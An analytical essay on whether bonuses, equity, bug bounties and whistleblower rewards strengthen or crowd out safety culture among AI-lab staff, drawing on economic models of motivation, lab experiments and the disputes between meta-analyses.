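# Do financial incentives strengthen or crowd out safety culture inside AI labs?

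## Safety culture, crowding out and the four ways AI labs could pay for safety

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ safety staff, whose main work is finding, measuring or reducing the risks of those models. Many of them say they took the job to prevent harm. A lab can pay them to take more care, and a government can pay them to be more candid. Economists and psychologists have disagreed for about fifty years about whether such payments add to the motive people already have. Some hold that a payment can displace that motive, an effect economists call crowding out, so that a person who once reported dangers out of duty comes to report them for the fee and stops when the fee stops. Others think this effect is rare or small, and that a payment can even strengthen the motive, for instance by showing people that their work is respected, which is called crowding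 in.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of crowding out inside an AI lab. Most of the evidence comes from psychology laboratories, charities, hazardous industries and the enforcement of financial law, and applying it to AI labs requires some care.

The public argument about AI labs already includes the suspicion that money and conscience don't mix. The safety employee David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and criticised the company in The Atlantic. 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some readers online then wanted a rule requiring anyone who announces a departure from an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. It also quotes a harsher commenter on the forum Hacker News, who mocked people who make enough money in AI and then feel free to speak about it. But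 if wealth is what lets a safety employee speak, then the money made it easier to act on conscience rather than replacing it, though the commenter probably did not intend that reading.

### Four payments

In a bug bounty, a lab pays people who find and report flaws under published rules. Most recipients are outside researchers, who might, for example, find a way to make a model give dangerous instructions.

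A safety bonus is extra pay that a lab gives employees for meeting a safety target or finishing specified safety work. The target might be having few incidents or getting a good rating from a manager for how carefully the team behaved.

Equity is pay in company shares or rights to shares. It vests (becomes the employee's to keep) as the employee stays at the lab. Its value rises and falls with the company's, regardless of what the employee does or fails to do for safety.

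A whistleblower reward is a payment to someone whose report of wrongdoing leads to enforcement. The reward is usually a share of the penalty, and a government agency typically pays it, often to an employee of the company at fault.

Of the four payments, only equity rewards company value. Bounties, bonuses and whistleblower rewards pay for a safety act, which may be well or badly specified. An employee who delays a launch for a month to rerun a test may raise the company's value by preventing a disaster, or lower it by letting a rival ship first, and nobody can tell which at the time. Most of the laboratory evidence on crowding out concerns what psychologists call contingent rewards, which depend on doing, finishing or doing well at a specified task. It therefore applies more readily to a bonus than to a share grant that depends mainly on staying employed.

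Bug bounties mostly pay people outside the company, so they can affect its internal culture only through the staff who receive the reports and decide whether to welcome them.

### Safety culture as behaviour

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger when they have something to lose by doing so. That condition matters because almost anyone will mention a hazard when they have nothing to lose. It also makes safety culture observable. We can look at whether an engineer who sees an odd test result reports it that day or after the launch, whether anybody will stop a training run on an ambiguous alarm, and whether a team lead tells an executive that the model isn't ready once the company has announced a date. A lab can be sincere in its statements about safety and still do badly on all of these.

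The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a panel of outside experts, takes this approach in its "reporting culture" indicator, which covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that someone will address them. The evidence includes past whistleblowing cases, the enforcement of non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company), how leaders treat dissent, and departures linked to safety. Leaks also count, on the reasoning that staff have less reason to leak if managers fix problems internally. The institute says a company with a good reporting culture would have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the previous 24 months. This standard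 is usable, though a survey records what staff say about their willingness to speak up, which is less direct evidence than observing whether they do.

Much of what the public knows about behaviour inside the labs comes from people who quit. Robinson, the most recent prominent example, spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In his essay of 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature,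 guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He blamed the habit of sprinting from launch to launch rather than a missing rule, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) noted.

Robinson's comparison was with nuclear power stations and busy airports. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a fuller but rather breathless Chinese retelling of his essay by 华尔街见闻, explains that such places rely on layers of redundancy and slow planning so that one person pressing the wrong button does not cause a meltdown. Robinson said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a reactor. He also described how a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training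 but did not shut it down, and staff halted the run by hand two and a half hours later. The episode is ambiguous evidence about culture. Staff may have felt they were not entitled to stop expensive work, or it may only be that nobody had built an automatic cut-off or was watching the alarm.

OpenAI disputed this account and said it keeps strengthening its practices. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said in a statement carried by The Express Tribune. The essay followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but press coverage did not link the dismissals to Robinson's exit.

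This resignation is stronger evidence because Jan Leike made nearly the same charge when he left OpenAI in 2024. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as an article in Lawfare recounted. But both people left unhappy, and colleagues who think the culture is fine have little reason to write essays about it.

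Robinson complained about speed, confidence that the company could always fix problems afterwards, and a shortage of people from industries where people have learned to be cautious. Leike said that his team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly pledged it 20% of the company's computing resources. Neither complaint was about pay, and a bonus for safety work would not have given Leike's team more processors or changed a launch date. The question of whether safety staff lack motivation therefore comes before the question of whether money corrupts their motives.

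### What outside assessors measure

Outsiders see a lab's safety culture mostly through its documents. Stelling and Murray, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, and their colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, three of which concern culture. "Tone from the top" requires language that makes clear that leadership is committed to managing risk. "Risk culture" requires a commitment to build a risk culture or its components, such as risk training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" requires clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to employees speaking up when the company breaks its own rules. These three criteria carry a tenth of the weight of the governance section, which is a quarter of the total, so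 culture accounts for 2.5% of a company's overall score.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. On speak-up culture, seven companies scored 10% or less, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 reached 90%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic earned its score by promising an anonymous channel to the officer responsible for its safety policy, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

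Five of these companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's index, which draws on codes of conduct, company surveys and press reports as well as frameworks.

| Company | Culture score, Stelling and colleagues | Speak-up score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute | Whistleblowing policy quality out of 10, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 90% | B | 5.7 |
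| OpenAI | 20% | 25% | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 3% | 0% | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | 58% | 75% | F | 1.0 |

xAI is the row to look at. On the wording of its framework it has the second-best culture of all twelve companies. The index's reviewers gave it a failing grade for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Google DeepMind and Meta show the reverse pattern, with almost nothing about speaking up in their frameworks and middling policies elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues themselves warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and the table suggests taking that warning seriously.

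A better policy does not guarantee better behaviour either. The index's reviewers judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies, most sharply at Meta, which was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy by then, and it did so after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had published one too. But all nine companies in the 2026 index scored zero on monitoring for retaliation after an investigation closes and on measuring whether their reporting systems work. A zero can mean that a company disclosed nothing, so some may do these things privately. The institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue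 safety culture.

Neither assessment examines how companies pay for the behaviour they want. Of the index's 37 indicators, only the one on bug bounties concerns rewarding individuals for something they do for safety, and Stelling and colleagues' three culture criteria do not mention pay. So nobody can look up whether staff speak up more at labs with safety bonuses or larger equity grants.

### What a payment could change

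Even with such data, judging whether a payment worked would involve several questions, because a payment can affect a person's motivation, their behavior and the group's culture differently.

Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a month looking for flaws in a safety test because she cares whether it works. The lab then introduces a bonus for flaws found, and she now spends twelve hours, seven because she cares and five because of the bonus. The bonus has crowded out three hours of her original motivation, but a manager who looks only at behaviour will call the scheme a success because her total hours have risen. If the lab later cancels the bonus and her original motivation does not return, she will spend only seven hours a month on the work.

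Rewarding warnings can weaken a lab's safety culture even when no individual's motives change. If colleagues begin to suspect that each warning is a bid for money, they will discount warnings, including the sincere ones. But a visible reward might instead convince a nervous junior employee that the company wants to hear bad news, and reporting might then become ordinary. The number of reports could rise in either case, or because the systems have become more dangerous.

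Pay also affects who takes or keeps a job, which economists call a selection effect, as distinct from its effect on how a given person behaves. If a lab doubles its salaries and its safety team then raises fewer concerns, the old members may have become less willing to speak up, or they may have left and been replaced by people who came for the salary. The two explanations call for different remedies, and a lab cannot tell them apart by surveying only the current team.

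Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, while moral motivation is wanting to do it because it is right or protects others. A researcher who studies how a neural network works may have plenty of both. But the best-known crowding-out experiments tested intrinsic motivation, by paying people for puzzles and games they already liked and then watching whether they carried on once the money stopped.

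Hardly anyone enjoys the acts that make up a safety culture, such as reporting a colleague's mistake or telling an executive that the launch has to be delayed. People do these things because they think they ought to, so the puzzle experiments, which dealt with enjoyment, apply to them only by analogy. Payment may weaken a sense of duty less than it weakens enjoyment, since a person who is paid to prevent a disaster still believes the disaster would be bad. Or it may weaken duty more, because it puts a price on something she had regarded as an obligation and gives her colleagues, and perhaps her as well, a reason to doubt why she spoke up.

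## Why a payment can weaken or strengthen a motive

Economists usually assume that motives add up. On that assumption, the engineer who spent ten hours a month looking for flaws without a bonus, and five because of the bonus, would have worked fifteen hours in total rather than twelve. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) call this the separability assumption. They surveyed fifty economic experiments and found that it often fails, usually through crowding out and less often through crowding in.

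Theorists have at least half a dozen explanations for why a payment can weaken or strengthen a motive, and these lead to conflicting advice. Depending on which is right, a lab that wants more care from its safety staff should pay them a lot, pay them without promising the money beforehand, or leave their pay alone and redesign their jobs.

### Harm from any payment and harm that grows

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate two kinds of damage. Categorical crowding out happens because a payment exists, whatever its size. Marginal crowding out grows with the amount. In their model, a person who receives a payment *s* for some action has a moral or intrinsic motive for it of

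v = λ₀(1 + λc + λm·s)

where λ₀ is the motive she would have with no payment, λc is the categorical effect and λm the marginal one. Negative values of λc and λm mean crowding out and positive values mean crowding in.

As an invented example, suppose an engineer's effort is e = m + b, where b is the payment and m is her own motive, which is 10 when nobody pays her. Any payment at all cuts m by 3, and each unit of payment cuts it by a further 0.2. With a payment, her effort is then e = 7 + 0.8b.

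| Payment | Her own motive | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 3.75 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Payment ends, loss of 3 persists | 7 | 7 |

A lab that cautiously tries a payment of 2 gets less effort than it did without paying, and a payment of 3.75 leaves effort unchanged. A lab that pays 5 gets one extra unit of effort, while the same payment would have produced five extra units from someone with no motive to lose. If the lab cancels the scheme after a year, it has gained one unit of effort that year but loses three in every later year. If each unit of payment cut the motive by more than one unit, no payment would be large enough to raise effort, because every increase would reduce it further.

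In the formula, the damage is proportional to λ₀, so a payment weakens the motive of the most committed people most. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite several experiments that found the same pattern. The numbers above correspond to λ₀ = 10, λc = −0.3 and λm = −0.02. If the engineer has a colleague whose own motive is only 2, a payment of 2 to each raises the colleague's effort from 2 to 3.32 and lowers the engineer's from 10 to 8.6. Their combined effort falls from 12 to 11.92, so a manager who watches the total sees almost no change, even though the engineer has cut her effort by a seventh.

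The last row of the table assumes that the loss outlasts the payment, which may be false. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the issue with their own diet. Both ate more pasta after moving to Italy, but only what they eat back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would show whether their tastes had changed or they were just fitting in. If a payment works like a signal about the present situation, the motive should recover when the payment ends, but if it changes what people learn to value, the motive may not recover.

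### Control and interest

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan attribute the loss of motivation to a loss of autonomy. In their self-determination theory, people stay interested in an activity that lets them feel competent and in charge of what they do. Suppose a researcher chooses for herself which model failures to look for, and the lab then offers her a bonus for each test she completes. After a while she sees the bonus as her reason for testing. Her sense of having chosen the work fades, and her interest fades with it. When the bonus stops, she has neither the money nor the interest to motivate her.

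The theory gives money no special role. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that close supervision and arbitrary deadlines reduce interest in an enjoyable activity in much the same way. So the theory predicts that a quota of tests would do harm with or without a bonus, but that an unconditional raise would do little harm. The theory also allows for crowding in. Bardach and Murayama point out in *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025) that, on Deci and Ryan's view, a reward can help if it confirms that a person is good at what she does. A prize for an unusually clever test might do that. Evidence that supervision without money leaves people's interest intact, or that an unconditional raise reduces it as much as a bonus does, would count against the theory.

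Bardach and Murayama think the effect of a reward depends a lot on its timing. Somebody learns a little about a subject, notices a gap in what she knows, and enjoys filling it. The new knowledge reveals further gaps, makes the subject look more important and makes her better at pursuing it, so her interest keeps growing. An outside reward can start this process for someone who would otherwise never begin. Once the process is under way, though, a conspicuous reward can interrupt it, because the learner begins to wonder whether she is learning for the reward.

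On this account, a lab could sensibly pay a software engineer to spend a few months learning interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), but the same payment could harm the motivation of a researcher who already thinks about little else. Bardach and Murayama advise against stopping a reward too early or prolonging it, but this is hard for a manager to apply without being able to see the loop. They say the idea is still theoretical and has little evidence behind it. Its central step also conflicts with Deci and Ryan's theory, in which people may come to accept an outside goal as their own, but this never turns into enjoyment. A straightforward test would compare paid and unpaid beginners a year after the payments end. If the paid group shows no more interest than the unpaid group, Bardach and Murayama are wrong.

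### What staff infer from an offer

A worker may also lose heart because of what she thinks the employer knows. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, model a worker who is unsure how hard or unpleasant a task will be and an employer who does know. If she tries, she succeeds with probability θ. She values success at V for its own sake and gets a bonus b on top. She tries if

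θ(V + b) ≥ her estimate of the cost.

An employer who knows that a task is unpleasant expects the worker to have heard that it is and to need persuading, so he offers more pay. She understands this, so a generous offer makes her expect the task to be more unpleasant than she had thought.

Suppose θ is one half, V is 10 and she estimates the cost at 4. Without a bonus she expects to gain 5, so she does the work. The lab then offers a bonus of 4. Her expected gain rises to 7, but the offer makes her suspect that the cost is nearer 6. She still does the work. When the lab withdraws the bonus, her expected gain drops back to 5, which is less than the cost she now suspects, so she turns down a task she used to do without a bonus. Bénabou and Tirole prove that in their model a larger bonus always gets more effort while it lasts and leaves the worker with a lower opinion of the task. The model therefore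 can't explain an immediate fall in effort like the one from 10 to 8.6.

How well this applies to safety staff depends on what the bonus rewards. An experienced evaluator probably knows better than her managers how tedious an evaluation is, so she would learn little from a bonus for running one. But her managers may know more than she does about what happens to people who bring bad news. If a lab offered a large bonus for raising concerns before a launch, its staff could reasonably infer that raising them is bad for a career.

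Staff also draw conclusions from an incentive about what their employer thinks of them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes recount how Boston's fire department ended unlimited paid sick leave in December 2001 and began docking the pay of anyone who took more than fifteen sick days. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. The firefighters may have resented being distrusted, but they may also have seen the fifteen-day limit as an entitlement, and the cancelled bonuses gave them a second grievance. The case is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism.

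Workers can infer something encouraging from a payment. A manager given a new division to run, with performance pay, learns that the company rates her highly. An unpromised reward given after the work is done can also encourage people, because they learn from it that what they did was valuable. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a bonus discourages a worker only if the employer knows something relevant that the worker does not, and if employers are more inclined to offer bonuses for bad tasks or to weak workers.

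A lab could test this by handing out bonuses in an open lottery. Staff could infer nothing from getting one, so any loss of motive would need another explanation. Ordinary company records are much less useful because employers offer the biggest incentives where they expect the least effort. An observer who simply correlates bonuses with results may therefore conclude that bonuses backfire even when they work.

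### Doubt about the motive

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) considers how payment changes what other people infer about a worker's motives. People differ in how much they care about doing good and how much they care about money, and others can't observe either directly. Someone who does a good deed for free shows that she cares about doing good, but if she is paid, she may just want the money. If she was motivated partly by being known as a decent person, the fee gives her money but reduces that reputational reward. The readers who wanted people leaving AI companies on grounds of conscience to disclose their shareholdings were applying the same reasoning.

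In the simplest version, where public spirit and love of money are unrelated, the weight that observers give to a good deed as evidence of public spirit is

1 / (1 + y²σy²/σa²)

where y is the rate of pay, σy² is how widely people vary in their love of money and σa² is how widely they vary in public spirit. If they vary equally in both, the weight is 1 with no pay, one half when y is 1 and one fifth when y is 2. The supply of good deeds can then fall as pay rises over some range, and only large payments make up the loss. Very small payments can be the worst of all. Where people dislike looking greedy, and observers are much less sure about greed than about public spirit, supply can drop sharply as soon as there is any payment.

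A payment can weaken a motive even when nobody else is watching. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people remember what they did better than why they did it, and that they judge their own character partly from what they did. An engineer who once took a bonus for reporting a hazard may wonder years later whether she would have spoken up without it.

This makes the theory hard to refute. It most naturally predicts that a payment does most harm when colleagues can see both the deed and the fee, so a confidential bonus for reporting hazards should put off fewer people than a public one. But if confidentiality made no difference, a defender could attribute the result to self-image. A better test is to let people give the money away, which should restore the meaning of the act. In a blood-donation experiment, it did so among women. The model also allows for crowding in. If the most public-spirited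 people tend to care least about money, a paid good deed loses less of its value as evidence of public spirit, and at some rates of pay it can be stronger evidence than an unpaid one.

### A duty with a price

Richard Titmuss argued in a 1970 book that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood, because payment gives people what he called a "market mentality". Economists who reviewed the book, including Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, were mostly unconvinced, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede that there was little hard evidence at the time. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey later took up the argument, most famously with a survey in which support for a local nuclear-waste site halved once the government offered compensation.

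An offer of money can change a person's motive by changing what sort of situation she thinks she is in. She considers what people need when she is with her family and what things cost when she is in a shop, and being offered money can lead her to treat a choice as she would a purchase. An engineer who finds a flaw the night before a launch would ordinarily ask whether it could hurt anyone. If the lab pays a bonus for reporting flaws, she may ask instead whether the bonus is worth an argument with her manager. If it isn't, she can stay quiet with a fairly clear conscience, because there is nothing wrong with turning down a payment.

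Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this moral disengagement, and they found results consistent with it in about half of their fifty studies. They also recount a memory of the economist Thomas Schelling, who was a young member of the US president's staff in the early 1950s. The staff worked late on Fridays and came back on Saturdays because they thought that they and their work were important. Then the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. The pay may have made the staff see Saturday work as an ordinary shift rather than a sacrifice. But the chairman proposed the meetings, and each one now cost the government money, so he may have stopped proposing them even if the staff felt the same as before.

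If a payment works by changing how people see the decision, most of the loss should come from being paid at all, whatever the amount. A bigger bonus might buy more reports, but it wouldn't restore the sense of duty. Wording should also matter a great deal. A lab that describes a payment as thanks for protecting the public should weaken that sense of duty less than one that pays the same sum as a fee per report. If relabelling payments never changed behaviour, the theory would be hard to believe. The right cue can also remind people of a duty they had been neglecting. In a Colombian experiment, villagers who faced a small fine for overusing a shared resource held back by more than the fine alone would explain.

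### Work that nobody measures

A bonus can damage safety work without changing anybody's motives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its running example is a teacher who is paid by test scores and so drills pupils in what the test covers and neglects their curiosity.

In one version of the model, a worker divides her time between an activity t₁ that the employer can't measure and an activity t₂ that it can. The burden of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, and up to a point she is happy to work without extra pay. On a fixed wage she doesn't mind how she splits her time, so she does both activities as the employer asks. If the employer then adds a bonus for t₂, she stops doing t₁, because an hour of it is just as burdensome as an hour of t₂ but earns nothing. When the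 result is worthless without t₁, the employer does best to offer no bonus. This holds even if the worker is not averse to risk, which earlier theories had treated as the main reason to keep incentives weak.

Labs can count completed evaluations and closed bug reports, but not the time a researcher spends wondering which dangers the existing tests would miss. They can count incidents, but a bonus for few recorded incidents also rewards people for not recording them, a familiar problem with injury bonuses in heavy industry.

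The all-or-nothing result depends on a worker who doesn't care how she spends her time, and safety staff presumably do care. Someone who cares about the unmeasured work would shift only some of her attention away from it. Rewarding measurable work can even increase the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing one activity makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measurable one gets stronger. Paying researchers to write up every failed test might have this effect, if the writing forces them to think about why the test failed.

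The model also points to two remedies that don't require changing safety pay. An employer can draw attention to a task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks, so a lab could reduce its bonuses for launching on time without paying people to be cautious. It could also split the jobs, so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest on a fixed salary.

This kind of neglect is easy to confuse with crowding out, because in both cases the lab pays for safety and gets less of it. But a worker who has only redirected her attention does more of the counted work than before, and she should return to her old habits as soon as the bonus ends. If the uncounted work never recovers, her motives have changed too.

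### Who takes the job

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) also holds motives fixed and varies who works for whom. Effort is e = b + m, the bonus plus the worker's own motivation, as in the earlier example before any crowding out. If an employer values success at π, and the worker values it less and has no better offer elsewhere, the employer's best choice is a bonus of (π − m)/2. When π is 0.6, a worker whose m is 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.25 and supplies effort of 0.35, while a worker whose m is 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and supplies effort of 0.45.

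So the larger bonus is paired with lower effort, even though in this model a bonus always raises the recipient's effort. Someone comparing two labs' safety teams could mistake this pattern for crowding out when it is entirely a selection effect.

Competition between employers further complicates the comparison. When others bid for the same people, an employer has to raise the bonus to match the outside offer, less a discount for the worker's motivation. High pay for safety researchers may therefore reflect what rival labs would offer them rather than how the lab regards their motives. In the model, motivation also depends on whether the worker and employer agree about the organisation's mission. If a lab introduced a safety bonus in the same year that it turned towards selling products, the change of direction might well reduce its staff's motivation, and people could wrongly blame the bonus.

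Higher pay could attract people who care mainly about money, or let a committed researcher with debts afford to take the job. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can tell which kind of person they are hiring, but real labs can't. To separate the effect of pay on who joins from its effect on how people behave, a lab would have to follow the same employees through a change in pay and compare them with those who joined afterwards. If the existing employees also behave differently after the change, selection cannot be the whole explanation.

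Over a longer period the two effects mix, because newcomers learn from the people already there. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model motivated and selfish workers in two-person firms that produce nothing unless both make an effort, and let motivation evolve through socialisation. Hwang and Bowles (2017) find that when incentives weaken the way a society passes on its values, a planner who knows this should, under some conditions, use them more rather than less. In the earlier example, a lab might end up in this position if its staff's own motive fell to 7 for good and it still needed effort of 10, because it would have to keep paying 3.75 for what it once got free.

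## Laboratory experiments and the meta-analyses that disagree

The theories differ on whether a motive recovers once a payment stops, and psychologists can test this with experiments using puzzles and games. On average, people who were paid for such a task spend less time on it afterwards than people who were never paid. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how large this difference is and whether it matters outside the laboratory.

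### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

Edward Deci introduced the method in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), which reports two laboratory experiments with 24 undergraduates each and a field experiment with eight. In the first laboratory experiment, students came in on three days to work on Soma puzzles, fitting blocks together to match a drawing. Partway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, and the experimenter secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. On the second day, Deci paid one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved. On the third day, he told them the budget had run out.

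By then the paid group was spending much less of the break on puzzles than on the first day, while the other group's time had fallen by less. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the result as only marginally significant. Deci attributed the drop to a loss of autonomy. But the paid students may just have been annoyed to learn that they would no longer get a dollar for something that had earned them one in the previous session. Or they may have worked harder than the other group on the second day and grown tired of puzzles.

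The field experiment looks more like a job. Two teams of four wrote headlines for a college newspaper on different shifts. The experimenter, whom both teams took for a supervisor, secretly timed them. After four ordinary weeks, he paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then told them the money had run out. The other team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its bonus barely improved and tended to miss more work. Speed is an odd measure of enjoyment, though, because a writer who loves headlines might linger over them. And with only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could have produced the result.

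In the second laboratory experiment, Deci praised students instead of paying them. They stayed interested in the puzzles, while the students he didn't praise became less interested. In follow-up experiments in 1972, he found that money didn't reduce students' interest if they got it just for turning up. This exception became central to self-determination theory because it suggested that the effect of money depended on what people had to do for it.

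Critics, including Calder (1975) in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, soon attacked the methods. Ryan and colleagues, one of whom developed self-determination theory with Deci, concede that all three of the 1971 experiments were too small, that the groups differed in interest from the start, and that today the paper "would very likely not be published". In a simple comparison of two groups of twelve, a difference has to reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real difference is 0.4, an experiment of this size will detect it about one time in seven, and whenever it does, the reported difference will be more than twice the real one.

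Other researchers found the same pattern with different people and tasks. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) offered nursery-school children a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, these children spent significantly less time with the drawing materials than children who had heard nothing about an award. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review that compares psychologists' and economists' experiments, notes that the researchers had chosen only the children keenest on drawing, roughly half the group. Unusual enthusiasm tends to fade, but fading alone can't explain the difference because the unrewarded children were just as keen at the start.

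In a 2010 experiment by Kou Murayama and colleagues, half the participants knew in advance that they would earn money for succeeding at a stopwatch game, and the other half got a comparable sum as a surprise afterwards. Those who had expected the money played less in their free time than the others did, and in a later session without pay, brain regions that respond to rewards were less active in them. Receiving money can't explain these differences, because both groups received it. Disappointment at no longer being paid might still explain them, since only one group had come to expect pay for playing.

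### Two readings of the same experiments

By the 1990s there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. Judy Cameron and David Pierce published one in 1994 and concluded that the harm from rewards was minimal and mattered little for schools. Two years later Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the harm a myth. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied with a meta-analysis of 128 studies, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), and found that most rewards people expected in advance did harm.

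Meta-analysts usually express such effects as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose unrewarded students spend an average of 240 seconds of their break on puzzles, with a standard deviation of 120 seconds. A *d* of −0.40 would mean that rewarded students average 192 seconds. The groups would still overlap a lot. A randomly chosen rewarded student would spend longer on the puzzles than a randomly chosen unrewarded student about 39% of the time, compared with 50% if the reward made no difference.

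Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that rewards reduced how long people persisted with a task in their free time. The effect size (*d*) was −0.40 for rewards for working on the task at all, −0.36 for rewards for finishing it and −0.28 for rewards for doing it well. When researchers asked people how interesting the task was, the effects were less than half as large for the first two kinds of reward. Praise increased free-time persistence (*d* = 0.33).

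Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce answered in 2001 with another meta-analysis and concluded that rewards are not generally harmful. Despite their different conclusions, both camps found that praise helps and that promising people a tangible reward for merely doing an interesting task reduces their persistence afterwards. They disagreed mainly because they sorted the experiments differently.

One choice was whether to include dull tasks. Deci and his co-authors concentrated on interesting ones because, in their theory, a reward can undermine interest only where there is some. Cameron and her co-authors added the dull tasks and found that rewards made people more persistent at them. There is a good reason to analyse the two kinds of task separately. If half the experiments in a pool have an effect of −0.3 and the other half an effect of +0.3, the average is zero, which looks like evidence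 that rewards do nothing. But schools and employers often pay people because the work is dull, so a meta-analysis that leaves out dull tasks is a poor guide to whether rewards do harm in general. AI labs have both kinds of work, such as searching for a new kind of model failure, which can be absorbing, and filling in the incident log afterwards, which is usually dull.

The effect of rewards that depend on doing well is harder to resolve. Cameron and her co-authors found that people whose reward was closely linked to their level of performance were at least as motivated as those who got nothing, whereas Deci and his co-authors had earlier found a clear loss of motivation. Such rewards can be arranged in rather different ways. An experimenter might pay for each correct answer, or only for beating most other participants, and someone who wins in the second case also learns that she is good at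 the task. The average effect can be negative or positive depending on which arrangements a reviewer groups together.

Each camp also thought the other had made mistakes. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed. Ryan and colleagues say that Eisenberger and Cameron's conclusion rested on wrong numbers and misclassified studies, which the 1999 review identified, and that no one has significantly challenged the review's findings since. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 2001 reply. By then both sides had spent years defending a theory, and neither was a neutral judge of how to classify an ambiguous experiment.

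A newer meta-analysis mostly supports Deci's side. *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table compares its values of *d* with those from 1999.

| What earned the reward | Free-time behaviour, Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Free-time behaviour, Lehtivuori | Reported interest, Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Reported interest, Lehtivuori |
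|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | No clear effect |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 | No clear effect | +0.11 |
| Praise, no tangible reward | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

The close match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Lehtivuori sorted experiments as the 1999 review did and presumably included many of the same ones. Lehtivuori also found no clear loss of persistence from surprise rewards (−0.04) or from rewards that didn't depend on doing the task (+0.10).

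The row for doing a task well has the strangest results. People paid for doing well reported slightly more interest in the task than unrewarded people did, but then spent less of their free time on it. People may be bad at judging their own interest, but free time may also measure something besides interest. A student who enjoyed a puzzle may still pick up a magazine when the money stops because she feels the work is over. If so, the experiments overstate the loss of intrinsic motivation, although an employer hoping for unpaid effort would still get less of it.

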